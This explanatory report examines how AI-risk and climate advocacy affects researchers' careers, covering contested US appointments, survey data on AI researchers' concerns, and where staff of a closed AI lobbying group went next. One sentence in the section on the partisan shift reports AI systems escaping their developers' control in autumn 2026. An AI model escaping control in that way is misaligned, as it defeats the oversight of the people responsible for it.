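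Armstrong and Adamson mainly wanted to know whether women are judged more harshly than men for advocacy, and overall they found no evidence of this. But male raters considered the female scientists more dramatic and more biased than female raters did, which Armstrong and Adamson suggested was a sign of implicit bias among men.

| Median rating (higher means more of the trait) | By male raters | By female raters |
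|---|---|---|
| Female scientists, "dramatic" | 6.5 | 4 |
| Male scientists, "dramatic" | 7 | 6 |
| Female scientists, "biased" | 4.5 | 2 |
| Male scientists, "biased" | 4 | 4.5 |

The medians suggest a different explanation. Men rated the female scientists about the same as the male ones, and most of the gap between male and female raters came from women rating the female scientists more favorably. The gap could also be due to chance. Male and female raters were compared on 23 attributes for scientists of each sex, and five of the 46 tests produced a p-value of 0.1 or less, about as many as one would expect if men and women did not differ. The experiment also had only 23 female raters, so it could easily have missed a real penalty.

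### How protesting scientists defend their standing

For *Scientists as activists* (2026), Finnerty spent two years as an active member of Scientists for Extinction Rebellion, a British group of about 400 that supports climate protests. Its members try to look and behave like scientists even when they break the law. They wear lab coats and paste peer-reviewed papers onto buildings. When they planned a protest at the government's business department in April 2022, one member doubted that throwing paint, as another group of scientists had done, suited the image of a scientist. The group settled on pasting papers, spraying chalk and gluing their hands to the windows, and police arrested several members.

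The group admits only people with at least a master's degree in a natural or social science. At a march in 2023, members checked the facts on the placards together, told passers-by what they specialised in, and referred questions outside their field to each other. These practices are a sensible response to the worry that scientists overstep their expertise, but they are difficult to keep up in a crowd. A live-streamer expected an expert answer about woodland conservation from Finnerty, a social scientist who was carrying a placard about the loss of old forests.

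Members of the public, journalists and other activists repeatedly asked whether the protesters were real scientists, despite their credentials, and a *Daily Mail* caption called them "activists in lab coats". Some sociologists and anthropologists disliked the lab coats because they felt the coats misrepresented their work.

Members could also choose how much to risk. Nobody had to risk arrest, and Finnerty chose to film. When one member worried about their career while planning the protest at the business department, another replied, "You are among friends", but that reassurance came from within a group that already approved of protest. Finnerty sympathised with the group and studied it from the inside, so the study is much better evidence of how protesting scientists justify themselves than of whether their university colleagues accept the justification.

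### What AI researchers think of the warnings

AI researchers are less united about the danger of AI than climate scientists are about climate change. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers, collected in the summer of 2024. When asked to name the one thing that worried them most about AI, 11% named malicious use, the most common answer. About 5% named hype, 3% existential risk, and another 4% alignment or control.

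The survey discussed in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* shows that few AI researchers put extinction first among their concerns, so a colleague who campaigns about it will usually be talking to people with other priorities. It doesn't show that those people would think less of the campaigner. The article, written by a member of the survey team, goes too far in calling the results a corrective to media hype about existential risk, because someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction could still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

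The answers also varied with what researchers expected from the technology. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI with broadly human abilities, is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely than those who did not to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and less likely to worry most about hype (2% against 10%). Advocates may therefore be received quite differently from one department to the next. The researchers answered in 2024, when AI was much weaker, and the balance of opinion may have shifted since.

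Some kinds of AI advocacy should meet little resistance. Two thirds of the respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, and a majority thought the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the full report on the same survey, researchers also think it is more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. A researcher who campaigns to make companies liable for harm is thus asking for something most colleagues seem to support in principle.

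Scientists probably judge a warning about AI partly by who gives it. Researchers in universities, companies and government agreed to a similar extent that computer scientists are best placed to understand the risks of AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes about 100 interviews from 2022 in which machine learning researchers preferred technical material, usually by other machine learning researchers, to philosophical arguments. The paper's own survey found that many AI experts know little about the core concepts of AI safety. An applicant for a research job may therefore have to explain the argument about AI risk to the hiring committee as well as defend having campaigned on it, and will find both easier with strong technical papers.

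Affiliations can be harder to defend than arguments. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one critic objected to the influence of effective altruism on the AI industry and its regulation. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replied that such criticism was "probably hard to head off". She could point to an article she had written on the counterarguments to extinction risk, but she could do little about the association short of denouncing the movement.

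### What prominent researchers say it cost them

In *Facing AI extinction*, the AI researcher David Krueger wrote in April 2023 that many contemporary researchers played down the danger of AI taking control, and asked why more experts weren't weighing in (Krueger, 2023). Two of the most famous people in the field weighed in within weeks.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped to found modern AI, left Google at 75 so that he could speak more freely, Fortune (2023) reported. But most people have retired by that age, and he no longer needed anyone to hire him.

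Yoshua Bengio described mostly personal difficulties. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, told TIME that it was "very challenging psychologically" to realise that his life's work might be catastrophic. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he complained about a May 2023 BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over that work, a statement he said he had never made. He also described disagreeing strongly with other leading researchers, whom he still considered rational colleagues with humanist values like his own.

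Both men kept an audience. MIT Technology Review later included them in a set of interviews, introduced in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, with prominent people still worried about AI. Attention also brought criticism. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* drew on a journalist's report from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and criticised Bengio and other researchers for overlooking AI's everyday problems in favour of imagined ones.

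Hinton and Bengio had established their reputations decades before they warned about AI risk, which is roughly the order the younger climate scientists hoped to follow. Colleagues who thought they were wrong about extinction still had to respect their research. A postdoc with three papers has no such reputation and can't retire in order to speak freely, as Hinton did.

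## Government appointments contested over AI safety ties

Researchers mostly judge their colleagues in private, but disputes over government appointments often reach the newspapers. Between 2023 and 2026, critics in Washington objected to several people with links to AI safety, usually because of their ties to an employer, a funder or a movement rather than because they had campaigned. Of the people discussed here, only Collin Burns lost a government post over such an objection.

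| Who | When | Who objected, and to what | Kind of tie | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | April 2026 | The Trump administration, reportedly, to his work at Anthropic | Employer | Replaced within days |
| Paul Christiano | March 2024 | Agency staff, according to anonymous sources, to his links with effective altruism | Movement | Appointed the next month |
| Paul Christiano | July 2024 | Senator Ted Cruz, to his former job at OpenAI | Employer | Already in the post |
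| Horizon fellows | From October 2023 | Ethics watchdogs and AI researchers, to the donor behind their salaries and that donor's priorities | Funder and movement | Placements continued in both parties' offices |
| Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan | September 2024 (Matheny) and April 2026 (both) | Cruz and the Washington Examiner, to their links with AI companies and a donor | Funder, plus policy work | No job lost |
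| Dean Ball | July 2026 | A senior official and an adviser, to his views on regulation | Advocacy | Had already left government for OpenAI |

### Collin Burns

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Burns to direct its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office that tests advanced AI models. The Biden administration founded the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and, most recently, at its rival Anthropic. The department picked someone else for the job within days of choosing Burns.

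Anthropic was fighting the administration in court at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". The government usually reserves that label for foreign adversaries (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

Accounts of Burns's exit differ. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that the department switched to another candidate while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked him for being willing to serve but gave no reason for the change. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, also said he was hired and then fired.

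Commerce replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned after three months, and a Commerce official then said that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*. If so, the department dropped Burns for a stopgap, which suggests that the problem was Burns rather than that it preferred Fall. Commerce may still have preferred Fall, but departments usually compare candidates before they choose one.

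Burns was penalized for his employment at Anthropic, not for campaigning. Nobody seems to have accused him of saying anything objectionable in public, and no one is reported to have minded his time at OpenAI. But the two kinds of penalty overlap, because Anthropic itself has a public position on AI. In autumn 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of trying to manipulate the government by "fearmongering" about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). People who work for an outspoken company can therefore be treated as advocates because of what their chief executive says.

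The administration's relations with Anthropic were already improving when Burns lost the job. On April 17, six days before the news broke, the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei* (2026) described a potential thaw. Talking to Anthropic while refusing to let its former researcher run a testing office may be consistent, because the office also assesses Anthropic's competitors, which might not have trusted Burns to be fair. The ethics rules for new officials would also have barred him from some decisions about Anthropic for a year.

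Burns may have needed approval from more people than he expected, because the White House could still reject a candidate who satisfied the Commerce Department. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center, according to a report in The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

### Paul Christiano

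Paul Christiano was more closely associated with the AI safety movement and got a senior job at the same office. He had run a team at OpenAI that worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In March 2024, before his appointment was public, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that houses the office, had threatened to resign over the appointment.

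The staff reportedly feared that Christiano's links with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the long-term future deserves priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also complained that managers had rushed the hire. The evidence for a revolt is thin, since VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous people with "direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many employees had made the threat.

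Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on biological, chemical and nuclear dangers that President Biden had ordered. He also defended quick hiring as necessary to meet the president's deadlines, but he understood the scientists' apprehension. NIST had always done carefully grounded measurement, and it now had to design tests for hypothetical risks. Some of the hostility may therefore have been toward the new mission that Christiano would carry out.

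Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Christiano head of AI safety anyway in April 2024, along with four other leaders, whom she called "the best in their fields", according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion*. NIST's director publicly welcomed them. The critics' authority probably mattered more than which man had the more controversial record. Christiano's critics worked below Raimondo, who made the decision, while Burns's reported critics could overrule the department that wanted him.

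Three months later, Christiano was criticized for his ties to the AI industry rather than for worrying too much about AI. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Raimondo that some officials in charge of AI policy were closely tied to the companies that dominate the industry. His first example, in a footnote to the letter, was Christiano's job at OpenAI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

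### Horizon's fellows in Congress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that pays technology experts to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets outside organisations lend staff to the government in this way. Horizon's first money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to effective altruism. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance the foundation. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows (Bordelon, 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*).

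Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows could help write laws that affected their backers. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and his foundation had given OpenAI $30 million. David Skaggs, who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared instead that attention to extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy.

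Critics judged the fellows by who had paid them, and nobody had to show that a particular fellow had campaigned for anything.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which the foundation said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, the foundation promised ideological diversity and said candidates need not hold any particular worldview. The senators' offices mostly answered that senators make their own decisions. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson added that his fellow always worked under senior staff.

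The program survived the criticism. About two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited fellows. Many fellows went on to full-time government jobs, including two whose published profiles mentioned work on limiting chip exports, a policy that many effective altruists support. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows' views varied widely, and some had published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI.

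These figures show that a controversial funder didn't keep fellows out of Republican offices, but not how many offices rejected them. Offices also take less risk when another organisation pays a fellow's salary. The later job offers are better evidence because the managers had worked with the fellows by then.

Bordelon also described a problem closer to advocacy. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at the think tank RAND, emailed several people a proposal to require companies to have a license to develop advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. A RAND spokesperson explained that the draft wasn't final.

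That September Alstott testified publicly to a Senate panel that AI could pose existential risks, and the Republican senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott's private email, by contrast, became part of an exposé. Pielke's distinction between open and stealth advocates applies here, even if the request for secrecy had an innocent explanation.

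### Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan

Jason Matheny had ties to most of the institutions that worried critics. He founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. He worked on technology policy in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and then became head of RAND. He also joined Horizon's board and the trust that oversees Anthropic.

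In September 2024 Cruz wrote to Matheny about RAND's part in drafting Biden's executive order on AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He accused RAND of having financial and personal ties to AI companies that stood to benefit from the order. He also claimed that AI safety continued what he called the administration's censorship of social media, and he described NIST's standards as "woke".

The objection was mainly to funders and companies, but some of the evidence came from public advocacy. Cruz pointed out that all six recommendations in a RAND official's congressional testimony had ended up in the executive order, which an advocate would normally consider a success.

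Cruz also asked RAND to identify everyone who had worked on the order, everyone it had hired from the federal government since the order, and everyone there who had received pay from another organisation. A complete answer would have given a Senate committee the names of junior researchers and fellows, whether or not they had ever spoken in public.

RAND had already responded to the charge about its funding in 2023, when its spokesperson told Politico that strict guidelines prevented any funder from influencing its analysis. The spokesperson also said that RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat on the Anthropic trust for conflicts of interest and that he had no financial interest in the company.

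The dispute resurfaced in April 2026, the month Burns was replaced. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government documents to describe how Matheny had brought Buchanan, a senior CSET researcher, into the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Buchanan then helped design limits on advanced chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round.

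The evidence connecting Moskovitz's Anthropic shares to Buchanan's export policy is weak at several points. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he was in the White House, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so the public paid for his work there, unlike a fellowship funded by a nonprofit. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that ties to a think tank do not prove its donors dictated anyone's views.

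Buchanan said that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper asked RAND for a comment from Matheny but printed none.

Neither man seems to have lost a job over this. Both had left the White House before the documents came out, and Matheny still ran RAND in April 2026. The articles might still matter if either wanted another government post.

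### Dean Ball

Dean Ball's career is the best evidence in this group that public writing can lead to a government post. After about ten years at policy organisations, Ball left his job and started *Hyperdimensional*, a newsletter on AI policy, in January 2024. In *Know Thyself*, his newsletter post on leaving government, he said that his earlier work had mostly been in management and that the switch immediately reduced his pay. In April 2025, he became a senior adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan* introduced him as "living proof" that a newcomer could reach the highest levels of influence in as little as a year.

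Nihill noted in *OSTP taps policy scholar Dean Ball as AI, emerging tech advisor* that Ball had defended the AI Safety Institute and warned that the administration's dismissals of recently hired staff could threaten the institute's existence. Ball had also written about what might happen if powerful AI arrived while Republicans were trying to expand presidential power. The White House hired him anyway, and he helped write its AI Action Plan.

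But Ball had opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that divided the field in 2024, and was not a campaigner for a halt to AI. He had worked at the Hoover Institution, the Manhattan Institute and the Mercatus Center, all of which a Republican vetter would recognise as friendly. A defence of an AI safety office by someone with that background looks like independent judgment, while the same post by a former Anthropic employee might have looked like loyalty to the company.

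Ball left after about four months and said he did not leave because of a policy disagreement or political pressure. In June 2026 he told Axios he was joining OpenAI to lead a team on AI policy and the company's internal governance. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) called him a vocal critic of both the industry and the government, so OpenAI evidently didn't consider his criticism disqualifying.

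A month later, a senior administration official and a key adviser attacked Ball's views on regulation. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) suggested that this could complicate OpenAI's relationship with the government. This is the only one of these disputes in which the critics plainly objected to a person's published opinions, and Ball no longer worked for the government at the time. Because such a dispute can also harm the person's employer, a company or think tank that depends on access to officials may avoid an outspoken candidate even if its managers share the candidate's views.

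### Visibility or disagreement?

Visibility alone explains these cases poorly, and disagreement with those in power explains them only somewhat better. Ball was highly visible and got a White House job, while Burns and most of the Horizon fellows had little public profile and faced objections anyway. Officials turned on Ball over his opinions, but he had also disagreed with the administration before it hired him, and nobody reported that Burns had publicly disagreed with it.

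The cases are best explained if gatekeepers first judge which side a person is on and then read the rest of the record in that light. Ball's past employers marked him as being on the administration's side, so the administration could treat his criticism as advice. Burns's last employer was in a lawsuit with the administration, and without a public record of his own, he had little to counter that association. A few published articles showing independence from Anthropic might have helped him, but they might also have given his critics something to quote.

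These six people or groups can't establish how a public record of AI risk advocacy affects government appointments. They differ in seniority, job and year, and reporters chose them because someone had complained. None is a well-known campaigner for strict AI laws who applied to the Trump administration with otherwise conservative credentials, which would be the most informative case. Ball's rise is also weak evidence about the average newsletter writer's prospects, because writers who weren't hired don't get interviewed about it.

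### How AI safety became a partisan issue

In 2023 a tie to AI safety did not clearly mark someone as a Democrat or a Republican. Three senators led work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader. Two of the three were Republicans, and all three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly proposed licenses for advanced AI. Some of the sharpest criticism of the focus on catastrophe came from researchers concerned about civil rights. One of them, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called it "speculative science fiction". In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee criticised NIST for a lack of transparency over planned AI safety grants.

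Biden's executive order of October 2023 tied AI safety to a Democratic president. By the following summer, Cruz was presenting it as a project of large technology companies and a threat to free speech. In July 2024 he wrote to four agencies about staff whose salaries outsiders paid, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials*. He borrowed the conflict-of-interest argument from the 2023 critics but dropped their concern about algorithmic discrimination, a term he called an "alarmist phrase". Some people on the left could now distrust an AI safety researcher for neglecting discrimination, and some on the right for supposedly wanting to censor speech.

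The Trump administration removed "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025. Lutnick said that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". But Republicans were never united on the issue. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. A record of AI safety advocacy was a bigger liability with Cruz or Sacks than with Banks, so applicants needed to know the views of the person deciding as well as those of the party.

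The administration's position began to shift in spring 2026, as AI models became more powerful. Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, worried about the threat to banks. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive to those worries and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Sacks had left his White House role for an advisory council, but Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council reportedly carried on his work, including a push to override state AI laws.

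The change was more open by autumn. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked leading companies to practise "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. He then set up a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, and commissioned a report on risks. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. An applicant who had argued for safety testing in 2024 was now closer to official policy without having changed their mind, though one who had demanded binding limits still was not.

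Since the change in tone, no appointment had yet tested whether ties like Burns's still count. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and moved closer to the White House. The October Reuters story described a plan to transfer three senior officials there. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that staff had been instructed to report informally to a White House office. Both asked for anonymity to protect current employees from repercussions.

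Some critics worried that politics would influence the center's findings, while others hoped that access to the president would bring it more money and attention. The move gives political gatekeepers more influence over technical work, and the merit rules for career posts may protect job applicants less in practice than on paper. When Fall resigned in the summer, the Commerce Department expected to name a new director within weeks. The post was still vacant in November, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean, was filling in.

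## Where AI risk advocates went next

Newspapers cover contested appointments, but most AI risk advocates change jobs without controversy, and often the only public record is a line in a staff biography. Two famous advocates took official posts within months of calling for AI development to slow or pause. The lesser-known advocates whose next jobs are public mostly stayed in AI safety, often in research.

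### Ian Hogarth and Yoshua Bengio

In April 2023 the British technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for the race to build "God-like" AI to slow down. On June 18 the British government announced that he would chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute.

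The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, called Hogarth a leading authority on AI. It cited his visiting professorship at University College London, the start-up and investment fund he had founded, and the annual *State of AI* report he had co-written since 2018, but it did not mention the essay.

Ministers could have chosen Hogarth on those credentials even if he had never written the essay. But the essay's absence from the announcement doesn't prove that it made no difference to their choice. Ministers promised in the announcement to seize AI's "extraordinary opportunities", so it would have been awkward to mention there that the new chair wanted companies to slow down.

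The government's stated concern was Hogarth's investments. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models (the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT) or safety tools for them. The announcement included no condition about his opinions. The holdings may even have made his warning more credible, because an investor who calls for slower AI development is arguing against his own interest.

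The essay probably helped with recruitment. Hogarth publicly invited safety researchers to join the taskforce, and *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, shared the invitation. It introduced him as the essay's author and said he seemed to take existential risk seriously. Computer Weekly reported that within 11 weeks, the taskforce's research team included people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and the Center for AI Safety.

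The Center for AI Safety does advocacy as well as research. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of experts, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Having worked there evidently did not rule out a job on Hogarth's team. Hogarth had called for a slowdown himself, so he was unlikely to hold such a record against an applicant.

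Bengio signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That November, the British government announced at its AI safety summit that he would chair a scientific review of the technology, now called the International AI Safety Report. The report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies, so in Pielke's terms Bengio, an issue advocate, had taken a job as a science arbiter.

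Both men had established reputations before they spoke out, which probably protected them by lowering gatekeepers' initial suspicion. Seeing a protest record raised the hypothetical hiring manager's suspicion from 20% to 50%. If the manager already knew an applicant's work well and started at 5%, the same record would raise it to only 17%.

Timing also mattered. Rishi Sunak's government was preparing to host the summit when it chose Hogarth, so a call for caution suited its plans. The timing was less favourable for Collin Burns in Washington three years later, when the administration was in a lawsuit with his former employer.

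These appointments show that calling for a slowdown did not disqualify two eminent people from working for a sympathetic government. They are weak evidence of how publishing the same essay would affect a 25-year-old's career. Thousands of people signed the pause letter, and Bengio stands out among them partly because he got the post.

### The staff of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that lobbied Congress to require safety audits of the most advanced AI systems, is a better guide to what happens to ordinary staff. It was unusually open about its motives, and *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring* said that the group spoke to policymakers explicitly about extinction. It held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years. The center said it ceased most of its operations in June 2025 for lack of money and laid off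 most of its staff.

In May 2025 the executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published an appeal for donations that named 12 current or very recent team members. He wrote the list before the center closed, so what happened to people afterwards did not affect who was on it. Most of the 12 also lost their jobs for the same reason at about the same time, so the list is not limited to people who left for a better offer.

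| Person | Work at the Center for AI Policy | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Green-Lowe | Executive director | Senior research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers |
| Mark Reddish | Government relations | Senior research scholar at LawAI, a research institute |
| Jakub Kraus | Newsletter, podcast and events | Journalism fellow at Lawfare, then associate editor at the Center for AI Safety |
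| Joe Kwon | Technical policy analysis | Research staff at Guidelight AI Standards |
| Marc Ross | Communications | Left in May 2025 to write a book on globalization |
| Ivan Torres | Community organising | Apparently kept running the center's volunteer network |
| Claudia Wilson, Kate Forscey, Brian Waldrip | Policy analysis (Wilson); government relations (Forscey and Waldrip) | Unknown after a brief search |
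| Tristan Williams, Marta Sikorski Martin, Kristina Banks | Research (Williams); operations (Sikorski Martin and Banks) | Not searched for |

Four of the twelve people are known to have a new employer, and there is partial information about two more. A brief search did not find the next roles of three others, and nobody searched for those of the remaining three. The entry for Torres is a guess based on the Center for AI Policy's closing notice, which gives "ivan" as the contact for the volunteer network.

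All four people with a known new employer still work on AI, in jobs that involve research or publishing rather than lobbying. According to the MATS alumni profile *Thomas Larsen*, the center's founder left before the closure and became a researcher at the AI Futures Project, where he co-wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. He is also a guest fund manager at the LTFF, a grantmaker, a role that lets a former advocate influence which work in the field gets funded.

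None of the five is known to have gone into government, but this is weak evidence that officials rejected them. Even if a quarter of the center's former staff had moved into government, there would be a 32% chance of finding none among the four traced from the list. A federal hiring freeze was in force when the center closed, so agencies were turning away most applicants, whatever their record. Nobody knows whether any of the four applied.

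The missing people could change these results. Forscey had been a senior technology adviser to a Democratic congresswoman, Anna Eshoo, while Waldrip had been legislative director for a Republican congressman, John Mica, and had worked for a House committee. They were among the most likely to return to Congress or to lobby for someone else. People in those jobs often have no public biography, whereas research institutes usually publish one for their staff. If all six people in the last two rows had gone into government, half of the original team would be there.

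The biographies also differ in how openly they describe the advocacy. MATS's *Jason Green-Lowe*, the most open, states that Green-Lowe led a group that "lobbied Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation". Lawfare's *Jakub Kraus* names the center and describes Kraus's newsletter and podcast there. LawAI's *Mark Reddish* mentions earlier work in "AI safety advocacy and education" without saying where he did it.

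Joseph Kwon's MATS biography, *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*, lists his work for the research groups Forethought and GovAI, for LG AI Research and at MIT, but leaves out the Center for AI Policy. Short biographies leave out many jobs, and he may have thought this one less relevant to technical standards, so the omission is weak evidence that he saw the lobbying group as a liability. His work there is still easy to find, because the center's website has a profile, *Joe Kwon*, with links to his articles.

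### Why the jobs disappeared

The center's staff lost their jobs because its donors lost interest. Green-Lowe said that in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. In 2025 the center's income fell by more than half. Green-Lowe listed eight funders who had turned it down, and said none had offered a specific criticism. Some said other projects looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that the center wasn't worth funding.

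Someone who worked in government relations replied to the appeal, suggesting that press coverage had made federal advocacy riskier for well-known donors. Other explanations are at least as plausible. The center had hired too quickly and put some people in jobs that did not suit them, and two founding members had left early. Green-Lowe was also asking for money, which gave him a reason to emphasise the funders' failings over the center's own.

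Advocates can lose work even when no employer objects to their record. The center needed about $133,000 a month, nearly all of it for salaries and health insurance, and had $150,000 in reserve when Green-Lowe made his appeal. He said salaries were already well below the market rate. Someone who takes such a job accepts lower pay and a real chance of needing another job within two years. A later employer may see only a short stay on the CV.

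### Encode, PauseAI and the arrested protesters

There is much less evidence about groups that rely on young people or street protest. Encode began as a youth organisation and now lobbies for state AI laws. Its public biographies give the backgrounds of its staff but not where former staff went. Encode says its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, previously worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee and for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. He was a central figure behind SB 53, California's law on transparency for advanced AI.

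Calvin's move from one advocacy group to another fits the idea that campaign experience is most useful to other campaigners. But his Stanford degrees in law and public policy would have helped him get hired anyway.

Encode's staff have also attracted scrutiny that could follow them to later jobs. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported that several had worked for Democratic lawmakers or left-of-center groups. It cited an old version of a LinkedIn page showing that Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, had interned for the Democratic congresswoman Cori Bush, and noted that Encode had deleted a blog post criticising the federal immigration agency. Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, responded that the group was nonpartisan and worked with both parties.

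The newspaper used the party connections to question Encode's campaign in Republican states. An internship with a partisan politician may therefore cause a young advocate more trouble later than an article about AI safety, at least with gatekeepers from the other party. Deleting the evidence may not help, since a reporter can write about the deletion.

This report has no similar count for people who have left Encode or PauseAI. The later careers of PauseAI's former staff would be more informative than almost anyone else's, because the group campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, and that demand is harder to reconcile with a government or industry job than a request for audits.

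The later careers of arrested protesters are also missing, and it is too early to expect much for the most recent arrests. By early December, the students who occupied OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026 had had less than four months to look for work, and many may still be studying. Any effect on their job prospects would take years to appear, and would be visible only if someone kept track of those who dropped out of public life.

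### Into think tanks and universities

A few other careers show that think tanks and universities will take people from organisations that advocate on AI. Thomas Woodside did machine learning research at the Center for AI Safety before joining CSET, the Georgetown think tank, as a junior fellow paid through the Horizon program, according to CSET's *Thomas Woodside*. A director worried about affiliations would have noticed that he came from an advocacy group, but because his work there was research, a director worried about campaigning would have had little to object to.

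Mitchell Kominsky is a clearer case because he is still an advocate. He is a vice president of government affairs at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that lobbies on AI. The McCourt School's *Tech & Public Policy Center Names Global and National AI Governance Leaders* (2026) announced his appointment as a visiting fellow at Georgetown for autumn 2026, alongside a member of the House of Lords and the founder of a congressional fellowship program. Policy schools choose visiting fellows partly for their practical experience, so lobbying is a qualification. A committee hiring a permanent professor would give more weight to publications.

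### From government and industry into advocacy

Senior people also move into AI risk advocacy from other fields. On June 2, 2026, the Center for AI Safety announced a group of hires from the technology industry and national security. Its new president, Devin Kim, was an early employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and led work on the tools used to refine its Grok models.

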